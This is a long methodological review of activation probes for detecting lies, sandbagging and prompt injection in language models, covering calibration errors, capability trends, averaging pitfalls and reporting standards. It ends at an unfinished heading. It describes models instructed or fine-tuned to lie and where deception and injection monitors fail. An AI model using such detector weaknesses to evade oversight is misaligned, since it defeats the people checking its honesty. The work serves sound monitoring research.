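*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under system prompts that told it to be honest or induced it to lie. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

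The horizontal axis here is a general capability index, not parameter count. A larger model can have a lower index, as Llama 3.3 70B has an index of 14 and Qwen3.5 4B has an index of 27. The result is therefore not direct evidence for or against the claim that probe scores grow with model size.

Two of the detectors are activation probes. One uses the honest-and-deceptive prompt pair of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and reads the model's answer. The other, called Did-You-Lie, reads the token with which the model replies to a follow-up question about whether it lied. In the Gemma 4 family, the two probes give different trends:

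| Model | Capability index | Probe on the answer | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Changing the probe's training data can also reverse the ranking of two closely related models. With the original data, the probe on the answer scored 0.95 on Qwen3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen3.6 27B. With the more varied prompt pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, it scored 0.82 on Qwen3.5 27B and 0.92 on Qwen3.6 27B.

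Cooney and colleagues see the overall trend as some evidence that more capable models represent honesty more accessibly. But other things also changed with capability. The researchers tuned the layer and classifier type separately for each model, and they kept only the questions that the model could answer correctly, so the test questions differed between models. More capable models may also follow an instruction to lie more reliably, which would leave fewer mislabelled answers. A model's classifier can also have low balanced accuracy simply because its threshold is in the wrong place.

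### A threshold error in an earlier study

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Their paper describes averaging the token scores within each reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it. When Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate the result, they found that the released code instead pools the tokens of all replies and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. They could reproduce the published figure only with this version. After they corrected the calibration, the detection rate on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

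They do not explain why the pooled version gives a lower threshold, but differences in reply length could cause this. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short replies contribute 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0. But 2% of the replies average 3, so a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate per reply has to be at least 3. Any deceptive answer scoring between 0 and 3 is detected under the first threshold and missed under the second.

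This error does not affect the AUROCs in the original paper, but it does affect comparisons of detection rates between models or studies that calibrated the threshold differently.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

A model with a higher probe score may not be any better at using the information. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for grammar on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree, which links words such as a verb and its subject. One of them, the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance

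$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

matches the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Its score is the share of the true links that it recovers.

The researchers compared these scores with results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In regressions with one data point per model, none of the three probes' scores significantly predicted overall accuracy. When 13 grammatical phenomena were tested separately, the only significant result was for agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and its noun. Scores from a control probe that learned only how similar words are in meaning fitted accuracy on that phenomenon about as well, so the result is probably not about syntax.

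With 32 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The models also have different architectures, some of which required approximating sentence probability. Testing within each model avoids some of these problems. For four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe recovered the link that the grammatical contrast depends on, and whether the model got the pair right. The two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time.

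Manek's results on evaluation awareness look similar. Across the 11 models in the table above, the correlation between peak AUROC and accuracy when asked is about −0.09. The model with the highest AUROC, Llama 3.2 1B, was close to chance when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions.

### Moving a probe from one model to another

One way to avoid building a new probe for every model is to translate an existing one. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through pairs of models and fitted a linear map that predicts the activations of model A from those of model B. If $h_A \approx M h_B + b$, a probe with weights $w_A$ gives

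$$w_A^\top h_A \approx (M^\top w_A)^\top h_B + w_A^\top b$$

so $M^\top w_A$ works as a probe in model B. The last term is the same for every text and does not affect the AUROC. The map never uses the concept labels.

Across three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5) of B's own probe. These percentages look high partly because AUROC cannot exceed 1. For example, if B's own probe scores 0.97 and the translated one 0.90, the translated probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the above-chance AUROC. But the distance between the classes falls from 2.66 to 1.81 standard deviations, so the translated probe keeps only 68% of that distance. In the study, the translated probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance.

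The results suggest that the three models represent these concepts in partly corresponding ways. However, a probe could also transfer because it relies on a shortcut in the texts that both models represent. Some of the loss comes from an imperfect map, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the activations on neutral texts but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the concepts. The 12 results are not independent tests, because they all come from the same three models.

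### Isolating the effect of the model

Even two models with the same size, architecture and data would not get identical probe scores, because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT trained by the same recipe from different seeds, which allow researchers to measure this variation. A study of size would need something similar at every size. Let $X_{skp}$ be the score of the $k$-th model of size $s$ with prompt pair $p$:

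$$X_{skp} = \mu + \alpha_s + r_{k(s)} + v_p + w_{sp} + u_{k(s)p} + \varepsilon_{skp}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the effect of size and $r_{k(s)}$ is the effect of the training seed. The term $v_p$ is the effect of the prompt pair, $w_{sp}$ is its interaction with size, and $u_{k(s)p}$ is its interaction with seed. With one model per size, $\alpha_s$ and $r_{k(s)}$ always appear together, so adding prompt pairs or test items cannot separate them.

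Even small seed variation could matter. If scores varied between retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest and lowest scores of four models would differ by about 0.10 on average, even if size had no effect. The highest and lowest published scores of the four Qwen2.5 models that Noël studied differ by 0.102.

Training many large models is too expensive for most probing studies, but some cheaper comparisons keep much of the model constant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* followed Olmo3 from the base model through two stages of fine-tuning to the final reasoning model. Differences between these checkpoints cannot come from size or architecture, although the chat format may differ between them.

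Cooney and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3.5 27B. They either instructed the model to conceal a belief about the user's gender or fine-tuned it to do so. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed model and did worse after fine-tuning, which suggests fine-tuning caused the drop. The probe on the answer was already at chance on the instructed model, so fine-tuning cannot be the main reason for its failure. But the researchers retrained the probes for each fine-tuned model, so the comparison changes the probe as well as the model.

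## Averages that hide opposite effects

Studies of probes often average their results over several benchmarks, which can mislead for three reasons. First, a method may help on some benchmarks and hurt on others, so that the effects cancel. Second, if the methods or models were tested on different mixes of texts, the average can favor one even when another does better on every benchmark (Simpson's paradox). Third, the probe's scores may not be on a common scale across benchmarks, which distorts any measure that ranks all the texts together.

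### Cancellation and the choice of weights

In the earlier example, recipe A scores 0.90 on benchmark X and 0.60 on Y, while B scores 0.70 and 0.80. If X has weight $w$ in the average, A's lead over B is

$$0.20\,w - 0.20\,(1-w) = 0.40\,w - 0.20$$

A and B tie when X and Y have equal weight. A leads by 0.16 (0.87 to 0.71) when X has 90% of the weight, and B leads by the same margin (0.79 to 0.63) when Y does. The two effects of the answer template described earlier, +0.207 and −0.192, also nearly cancel when averaged.

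Researchers can weight benchmarks equally, by number of texts, by the precision of each result, or by how often such texts will come up in use. The ten deception datasets of Natarajan and colleagues range from 54 to 1,136 answers. Equal weighting gives each dataset 10% of the weight, while weighting by number of answers would give the largest 36% and the smallest 2%. Weighting by expected use suits practical decisions best, but it requires forecasting that use.

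Real probes can show much larger opposite effects than the example. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions, from harmless ones. They had 29 datasets and left out each in turn, training on the other 28 and testing on the one left out. With every text weighted equally, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message classified 77.5% of the texts correctly. MultiMax, a nonlinear probe that keeps the highest values over all tokens, reached 82.1%. These are some of the individual results:

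| Dataset left out | Texts | Linear, % correct | MultiMax, % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (malicious) | 1,020 | 100.0 | 6.6 | −93.4 |
| LLMail (malicious) | 10,000 | 79.0 | 22.4 | −56.6 |
| Mosscap (malicious) | 10,000 | 78.0 | 100.0 | +22.0 |
| OpenOrca (harmless) | 10,000 | 60.9 | 87.7 | +26.8 |
| xLAM (harmless) | 5,000 | 7.3 | 99.9 | +92.6 |

MultiMax is on average 10 points worse than the linear probe on the nine datasets with only malicious texts, but 11 points better on the 13 with only harmless texts. The harmless xLAM dataset contributes 2.7 points of the 4.6-point overall gain, and its weight depends on how many texts the researchers chose to sample from it.

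InjecAgent and xLAM both involve tool use. The linear probe classified nearly all the texts in both datasets as malicious, while MultiMax classified nearly all of them as harmless, so perhaps neither probe could tell the two datasets apart. The threshold was fixed at 0.5, and results on a dataset with only one class can't show whether a probe ranks texts badly or has its threshold in the wrong place.

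### Gains from matching the probe to the dataset

An average gain can also combine a very large effect with almost none. On Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets, the default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the probe that did best on their validation set reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When they tried their 16 probes for specific types of deception on each dataset and reported the best one each time, the mean rose to 0.797, which is 0.108 above the default.

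| Dataset | Default probe | Best of 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | +0.323 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 | +0.162 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | +0.139 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | +0.059 |
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 | +0.001 |

Excluding the first dataset lowers the average gain to 0.084. That dataset has even more influence on the relative gain, which the paper gives as 20.5%. Dividing 0.108 by 0.689 gives 15.7%, so the researchers apparently averaged the ten percentages. The 86.3% gain on the first dataset then accounts for 8.6 of the 20.5 percentage points.

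The gain of 0.108 is larger than someone could expect in practice, because the researchers picked each matched probe after seeing its results on the same answers. The highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, so an AUROC of 0.70 on it has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best would score 0.13 above its true value on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the probes all score the same answers and their errors are correlated. This bias can't explain the gain of 0.323 on the first dataset, where the standard error is only about 0.04.

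To see how stable the choice of probe was, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. On the first dataset, they picked the same probe in nine of ten splits. But on the "doubling down" dataset, the rankings in the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.20. The ranks show that matching is partly repeatable, but an unbiased estimate of the gain would have to use the chosen probe's AUROC on the half not used to choose it.

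Choosing a probe this way also requires labelled answers from the target dataset. The researchers therefore generated 16 new datasets, each with a known type of deception, and compared the probe designed for that type with the default probe. The matched probe did better on 12 of the 16. This supports matching probes to a known threat, although the prompts used to generate the datasets asked for the same kinds of deception as the probes' training prompts.

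### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, one option is better in every group but worse overall. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case involving two treatments for kidney stones. The first had the higher recovery rate overall, but the second had the higher rate for both small and large stones. The second looked worse overall because doctors had used it more often for large stones, which are harder to treat.

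The same can happen when researchers compare probes on two models. Suppose that each model has 1,000 test texts, but in different proportions:

| | Trivia | Sandbagging | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, accuracy (texts) | 0.95 (100) | 0.65 (900) | 0.68 |
| Model 2, accuracy (texts) | 0.90 (900) | 0.60 (100) | 0.87 |

The probe on model 1 is more accurate than the probe on model 2 on both benchmarks, but its overall accuracy is 0.19 lower because most of its texts come from the harder benchmark. Averaging the two benchmarks with equal weights gives an accuracy of 0.80 for model 1 and 0.75 for model 2.

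*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces the confusion over Simpson's paradox to the difference between averaged performance, which combines the groups' results, and aggregated performance, which merges the groups' data before computing a result. People expect a method that is better in every group to be better overall, and this is true of any average that weights the groups the same way for both methods. Two probes that classify the same texts therefore cannot show Simpson's paradox in accuracy.

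Averages can hide opposite effects when the models are tested on different texts, as in Cooney and colleagues' comparison of lie detectors. Fixing the weight of each question type in advance would remove the effect of a different mix of types, but not the effect of differences in difficulty within a type.

### Merging scores that are on different scales

Merging two benchmarks can reverse which of two probes has the higher AUROC, even when both score the same texts, because AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs that a probe ranks correctly, not an average over texts. Merging adds pairs in which the positive text comes from one benchmark and the negative text from the other. Suppose a probe scores every positive text 0.9 and every negative text 0.7 on one benchmark, and 0.4 and 0.1 on the other. Its AUROC is 1.0 on each benchmark. If the merged set contains equal numbers of all four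 kinds of text, a quarter of the pairs match a positive at 0.4 with a negative at 0.7, so the merged AUROC is 0.75.

In general, let $A_{gh}$ be the probability that a positive text from benchmark $g$ scores higher than a negative text from benchmark $h$. If $r^+_g$ is the share of all positives that come from $g$, and $r^-_h$ is the share of all negatives that come from $h$, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} r^+_g\, r^-_h\, A_{gh}$$

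*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) separates global AUC into terms within groups and terms between groups. With ten benchmarks of equal size and class balance, only 10% of the pairs used to compute AUC compare texts from the same benchmark.

Merging can also make a useless score look informative. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an artificial example in which a map coordinate predicts where points are dense with an AUROC of 0.73. Within the two halves of the map, the AUROCs are 0.47 and 0.50, so the coordinate helps only by distinguishing one half from the other. Similarly, a probe that recognised only which benchmark an answer came from could score above chance on merged data if one benchmark contained mostly deceptive answers and another mostly honest ones.

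David and colleagues report both versions for the seven datasets that contain both classes:

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Merged AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 |

The attention probe has the highest mean AUROC, but the linear probe on 16 tokens has the highest merged AUROC. The perceptron trails that linear probe by 0.019 in mean AUROC but by 0.098 in merged AUROC. David and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear probes rank texts well within a dataset but produce scores that are not comparable across datasets.

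Only about 12% of the merged pairs match a malicious text with a harmless one from the same dataset, based on the dataset sizes and class balances in the paper. BIPIA, a collection of hidden instructions in emails, code and tables, supplies about 48% of the malicious texts and 5% of the harmless ones. The merged AUROC therefore depends heavily on whether BIPIA's malicious texts score higher than other datasets' harmless texts.

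Another reason the scores may not be comparable is that the merged set combines scores from seven separately trained probes, one for each left-out dataset. Some of the perceptron's drop may come from differences between those probes, which would not arise with a single deployed probe. Training one probe without any of the seven datasets and using it to score all seven would separate this effect from a true difference in scale between datasets.

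The merged AUROC suits a probe that will apply one threshold to all kinds of text, and the mean suits a probe that can use a different threshold for each kind. Reporting both shows how much the result depends on comparisons between groups. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) compares the two for classifiers of tissue images by subtracting the merged AUROC from the size-weighted average within diagnosis groups. A negative difference would suggest that part of the merged AUROC came from telling the diagnoses apart.

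### Whether a comparison survives a different mix

Even two probes with a clear ranking on every benchmark can change places when the mix changes. Take the probe that scored 1.0 on each of two benchmarks, and let the first benchmark supply a share $q$ of the texts, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Its merged AUROC is $1 - q(1-q)$. Suppose a second probe has an AUROC of 0.90 for every kind of pair, within and between benchmarks. The first probe's lead is then

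$$\Delta(q) = 0.10 - q(1-q)$$

It leads by 0.10 on each benchmark alone but trails by 0.15 in an equal mix. It keeps its lead only if more than about 89% of the texts come from one benchmark.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, developed a test for such reversals. It assumes that the texts within each group stay the same and only the groups' proportions change. For groups with shares $q_g$ and positive rates $\pi_g$, the difference in AUROC between scores A and B is

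$$\Delta(q) = \frac{\sum_{g,h} q_g\,q_h\,\pi_g(1-\pi_h)\,d_{gh}}{p(1-p)}, \qquad p = \sum_g q_g\,\pi_g$$

where $d_{gh}$ is A's advantage over B on pairs with a positive from group $g$ and a negative from group $h$. The denominator is always positive, so the numerator determines who leads. The test searches for the lowest value of $\Delta$ over all the mixes that the researcher allows, and it has three possible outcomes:

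- Certified: a lower bound proves that A never falls behind in any allowed mix.
- Reversal: the search has found a specific mix in which B leads.
- Unresolved: the data or the computation do not settle the matter.

Checking a grid of mixes is not enough to certify that A leads in every mix, because B could lead between the grid points. The method therefore subtracts a correction that shrinks as the grid gets finer, or uses an exact search when there are at most four groups. The researchers also prove that A can win in every group and in every mix of two groups but still lose in a mix of three.

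The researchers applied the test to 35 scores for how uncertain Stable LM 2 12B was about its answers to questions from four tasks. These scores are not activation probes, but the AUROC comparison works the same way. The researchers used one half of the data to find mixes of the tasks that might reverse a comparison, and the other half to confirm them. In the confirmation half, one score beat the other on all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs, but in 66 of those 239 (28%) the other score won on some mix of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers replaced each score with its rank within its own task, using the first half to set the scale, so the reversals came from differences in scale between tasks.

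If one task really does contain more wrong answers, its higher scores may carry useful information that ranking within tasks removes. Ranking this way also requires knowing which task a new text belongs to.

Of 62 reversals found in the first half, 55 persisted in the second half with the same mix and labels, but only 13 persisted under all three definitions of a correct answer that the researchers tried. Reversals were much rarer in a study of image recognition, where 15 of 18 comparisons had the same winner for all four families of image corruption, such as blur and noise, and the test certified all 15.

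Some of these mixes may never occur, so a researcher interested in deployment should limit the test in advance to plausible proportions. Both scores must also predict the same labels for the same examples, so the test can compare two probes on one model's answers, but not probes on two models that each wrote their own answers.

### Estimating how much an effect varies

Reporting each benchmark's result separately shows possible opposite effects, but some variation between benchmarks will be noise. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) shows how hard such variation can be to interpret. Raju tested 170 image-recognition models on six datasets. For each model and dataset, Raju trained 100 probes, each on a random half of the dimensions, and measured how much their accuracy varied. Raju also measured the model's geometric stability, which is high if two random halves of the dimensions give similar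 distances between images. One would expect probe accuracy to vary less on more stable models, giving a negative correlation between stability and variation in accuracy.

| Dataset | Correlation | After controlling for LogME |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.294 | −0.318 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.337 | −0.513 |
| DTD | −0.405 | −0.371 |
| EuroSAT | −0.690 | −0.454 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.117 | −0.352 |
| Flowers-102 | +0.379 | +0.087 |

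LogME estimates how well a model's activations suit the classification task. Controlling for it removes most of the positive correlation on Flowers-102, and the rest is not significant. This is likely because some models with low stability suit that dataset so well that nearly any half of their dimensions works. The DINOv2 models, for instance, have the lowest stability of the 36 model families on Flowers-102 but also the least variable probes. When Raju controlled for the probes' mean accuracy instead, the correlation remained negative on four datasets and was not significant on Oxford Pets or Flowers-102.

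A random-effects meta-analysis treats the datasets as a sample and estimates both the average effect and how much the true effect varies. If dataset $j$ has an estimated effect $y_j$ with standard error $s_j$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects, the average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,y_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{s_j^2 + \tau^2}$$

Cochran's $Q$ adds up the squared deviations from a precision-weighted average, each divided by $s_j^2$. With $J$ datasets and no variation in the true effect, $Q$ would average $J - 1$, so a much higher value is evidence of an interaction between effect and dataset. A prediction interval then gives the range in which the true effect on a new dataset would probably lie:

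$$\hat\mu \pm t\,\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

The following figures come from applying this to Raju's correlations, after Fisher's transformation, which makes their errors closer to normal:

| | Average correlation | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.27 | −0.61 to +0.15 | −0.90 to +0.73 |
| Controlling for LogME | −0.33 | −0.52 to −0.10 | −0.76 to +0.30 |

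After the control, the average is clearly negative, but the correlation on a seventh dataset could still be positive. $Q$ is about 140 for the original correlations and 43 for the controlled ones, and chance alone would give about 5, so the effect varies across datasets in both cases. Effects of −0.1 and −0.5 also differ, so establishing opposite signs requires an interval above zero on one dataset and an interval below zero on another. The original correlations meet this condition, but the controlled ones don't, because the interval on Flowers-102 runs from about −0.07 to +0.24. All these intervals are probably too narrow, because the six datasets share the same models and many of the models belong to the same families.

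Medical researchers already combine AUROCs this way. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) converts each AUROC to $\log(\text{AUROC}/(1-\text{AUROC}))$, fits a random-effects model and converts the results back, which keeps the intervals between 0 and 1. It also reports prediction intervals and tests for differences between subgroups. In a comparison of two probes, $y_j$ should be the difference between their AUROCs on benchmark $j$. Its standard error should come from resampling the texts and scoring both probes on each resample, because the probes' errors on the same texts are correlated.

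Even a meta-analysis should not combine effects that have no common meaning. In another part of his study, Raju correlated stability with a measure of how similar activations remained after transformations. The correlation was +0.75 over 1,278 cases of one kind, such as random projections, and −0.47 over 948 cases of compression by principal components. Raju does not interpret a pooled correlation, because it would depend on how many cases of each kind the study included.

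### The case for averages

Separate results for each benchmark can seem to show opposite effects where none exist. Suppose one probe is truly better than another by 0.03 on each of ten benchmarks, and each measured difference has an independent standard error of 0.05. The better probe has a 27% chance of looking worse on any one benchmark, and a 96% chance of looking worse on at least one of the ten. The average difference across all ten has a standard error of 0.016, so it has the wrong sign 3% of the time.

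False reversals are even more common when standard errors ignore the correlation between related texts. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) simulated classification data in clusters, such as repeated observations of one person. When all observations in a cluster were equally correlated, ordinary 95% intervals for sensitivity (the share of positives detected) contained the true value about 29% of the time, compared with about 94% for intervals that accounted for the clusters. Related items in a probing benchmark can form such clusters.

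Searching many comparisons also produces false positives, about ten at the 5% level if 20 pairs of equally good probes are compared on each of ten benchmarks. Some of the reversals found may also be the same one counted twice. Yang and colleagues found that 20.3% to 47.8% of the Simpson's paradoxes in the real datasets they searched were redundant, for example because two variables divided the records into the same groups. If topic and labelling method both coincided with the benchmark in a probing study, a reversal by topic and another by labelling method would be a single finding.

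A compromise is to move each benchmark's estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on its noise:

$$\tilde y_j = \hat\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}\,(y_j - \hat\mu)$$

Suppose the average gain is 0.03 and true gains vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a small benchmark shows a loss of 0.07 with a standard error of 0.07, adjusting the estimate toward the average reduces the loss to about 0.004. With a standard error of 0.01, the adjusted loss would be 0.066. The adjustment therefore shrinks an apparent reversal much more when the benchmark is too small to measure it precisely.

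## What a probing study should report

Probing studies appear to have no agreed reporting standard, only proposals by individual research teams. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in a position paper, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, that interpretability research in general has no widely accepted way to audit experiments. For probing, they recommend follow-up tests that change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In their general guidelines, they also recommend using null baselines, such as scrambled labels, and reporting negative results. For activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, they recommend trying several sets of prompts. The experiments with prompt pairs suggest that probing studies should do this too.

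Behavioural scientists who use language models have a consensus-based checklist, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Some probing researchers follow strict rules without such a standard. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes on a model's decisions about whether to intervene, compared them with classifiers that saw only the text, averaged shuffled-label controls over five seeds and chose the layer without using test data.

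### Proposals and the failures behind them

Noël, Jayabahu, and Li and colleagues all give reporting advice based on their own experiments. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, a study of image classifiers.

| Proposal | What to report | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Noël | Every prompt pair's score, a control direction's score and spread, all pipeline choices | The trend with model size changed sign with the prompt pair |
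| Liang and colleagues | Training and checkpoint rules, the reference for comparison, the contents of the features, the test's error rates | Probes appeared to gain from features that added no information |
| Jayabahu | One frozen direction beside the refitted probes, behaviour split by the true label | Refitting reversed a probe's ranking, though it still passed validation |
| Li and colleagues | A metadata baseline, matched controls, intervals that resample whole tasks | A probe with an AUROC of 0.998 flagged scrambled text as readily as malicious text |

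Noël wants studies to report every prompt pair's score because a summary hides how much the scores vary. He cites as precedents Dodge and colleagues' *Show Your Work* (2019), on reporting distributions instead of single scores, and Bouthillier and colleagues' *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), on accounting for all sources of variance. A distribution is only informative if the researchers vary something that affects the score. Rerunning a logistic regression with new seeds adds nothing, even if switching to another prompt pair would change the score by 0.2.

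Researchers should calculate how many prompt pairs or texts they need from their own scores, because Noël's figure of about nine prompt pairs is not a safe general minimum. It depends on the favourable assumption described earlier, and an analysis that treats the evaluation texts and the deployment texts as separate factors calls for 56 evaluation texts. Noël also tested and withdrew a recommendation to ignore the first and last layers. On new prompt pairs, the interval for its effect on the generalizability coefficient included zero (−0.283 to +0.244).

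### Gains from features that add nothing

Liang and colleagues studied image classifiers that process different images along different routes, for example through different "expert" subnetworks. They trained one probe to predict from a classifier's outputs whether its answer was correct, and a second to predict this from the outputs plus measurements of the routing. If the second probe does better, the routing seems to contain information about errors that the outputs lack.

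To test this inference, they kept the real outputs and routing but replaced the "correct" and "incorrect" labels with random ones. The probability of each label depended only on the classifier's confidence, so routing could not add any information, a setup they call an exact label null. A small neural probe still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe showed none.

The cause was the rule for choosing when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the highest validation accuracy, but the researchers compared the probes by log loss, which also depends on how much probability a probe gives the correct label. On average, the software kept the outputs-only probe from epoch 18, although its log loss was lowest around epoch 56. For the probe with routing, the two epochs were closer together, at 37 and 42. The outputs-only probe was therefore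 undertrained, which made routing look useful. When the researchers used log loss to choose from the same training runs, the number of false gains fell from 50 of 120 to zero.

The repaired test was not sensitive, however. When they added a weak but real signal to the routing, it found the signal in none of 20 attempts in each of two settings. A permutation test, which compares the result with results for reshuffled routing, found it in 11 and 10 attempts. Liang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report four things:

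- how they trained both probes and chose the checkpoints
- what they compared the result with, and what that comparison assumes
- exactly what the outputs and features contain
- how often the whole decision rule gives false positives, and how often it detects effects of a relevant size

Logistic regression has no checkpoint to choose, so it avoids this fault. The experiment covered only image classifiers and two implementations of a neural probe, but the same mismatch could occur in any neural probe with early stopping.

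### Frozen and refitted probes

When a study compares prompts, training stages or other conditions, scores can differ because the model's activations changed or because the probe was retrained. Jayabahu proposes scoring one frozen direction in every condition, which rules out retraining as the cause.

Reporting scores from both refitted and frozen probes shows whether a conclusion depends on refitting. Jayabahu compared pairs of instructions under which Llama 3.1 8B lied at nearly the same rate. Within these pairs, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335, and the frozen probe's by 0.025. The frozen probe can fail when the task changes and works only within one model, so it isn't always the better measure.

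Researchers should also report the model's behaviour separately for each true label. Two models in Jayabahu's study always gave rivals the same answer. Their overall lie rates, 46.5% and 53.5%, look like inconsistent lying unless one splits them by the secret bit.

### Which claims the controls allow

Li and colleagues use the results of their controls to decide what a paper may claim. They would allow the claim that a probe distinguishes clean steps from one kind of injection on a particular data split. They would also allow the claim that their probe distinguishes malicious banners from empty rectangles, since it scored the banners well above the rectangles.

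They would not accept the claim that the probe detects malicious content if metadata alone separates the classes, or if the 95% interval for the AUROC on malicious versus scrambled text includes 0.5. They also do not accept the claim that the probe ignores content, because they tested too few harmless templates.

The rule about 0.5 depends on sample size. With 5,000 banners of each kind instead of 20, an AUROC of 0.52 would have an interval of about 0.51 to 0.53. Because that interval excludes 0.5, the rule would no longer forbid the broad claim, even though the probe could barely distinguish the two kinds. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large the AUROC has to be to support the claim.

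### How many texts a comparison needs

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate how much data it takes to tell two probing configurations apart, such as two models with the same classifier. Researchers first run both on a small pilot dataset and measure the gap $g$ between their accuracies. They then look for a training set large enough to bring each probe within $g/2$ of its best possible accuracy, so that the better configuration stays ahead. A standard bound from learning theory gives

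$$n = \frac{2\,\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(g/2)^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of different probes that the classifier could represent and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, here $10^{-8}$.

In one example, Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The probes had to detect whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. The pilot gap was 0.1313. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so a logistic regression has 769 weights, including the intercept. Zhu and colleagues set $|\mathcal{F}| = 2^{32} \times 769$, because a 32-bit weight has $2^{32}$ possible values. The numerator is then about 95.9 and the denominator 0.0043, which gives about 22,000 training texts. Validation and test sets, each a quarter of that size, bring the total to 33,000.

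This estimate is a rough heuristic. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, 1,024 training texts and 256 test texts were enough for this comparison. Their count of possible probes is too low. If each of 769 weights can take $2^{32}$ values, there are $(2^{32})^{769}$ combinations, and the formula gives about 7.9 million texts. The estimate also depends heavily on the pilot, because halving the gap quadruples $n$. In a comparison of BERT with simple word vectors, pilot gaps from 0.009 to 0.049 gave estimates from 4.6 million down to 158,000 texts.

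The simulations themselves are more useful for planning. They estimate power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and 80% is a common target. Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the texts that exactly one of the two probes classifies correctly. If probe A alone is right on $n_A$ texts and probe B alone on $n_B$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

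and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose A alone is right on 10% of the texts and B alone on 5%. A standard approximation gives about 470 independent test texts for 80% power. If the figures are 20% and 15%, the gap in accuracy is still five points, but the test needs about 1,100 texts. A pilot study should therefore record how often the probes disagree as well as their accuracies. Extra texts do not, however, reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompt pair.

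### A minimal report

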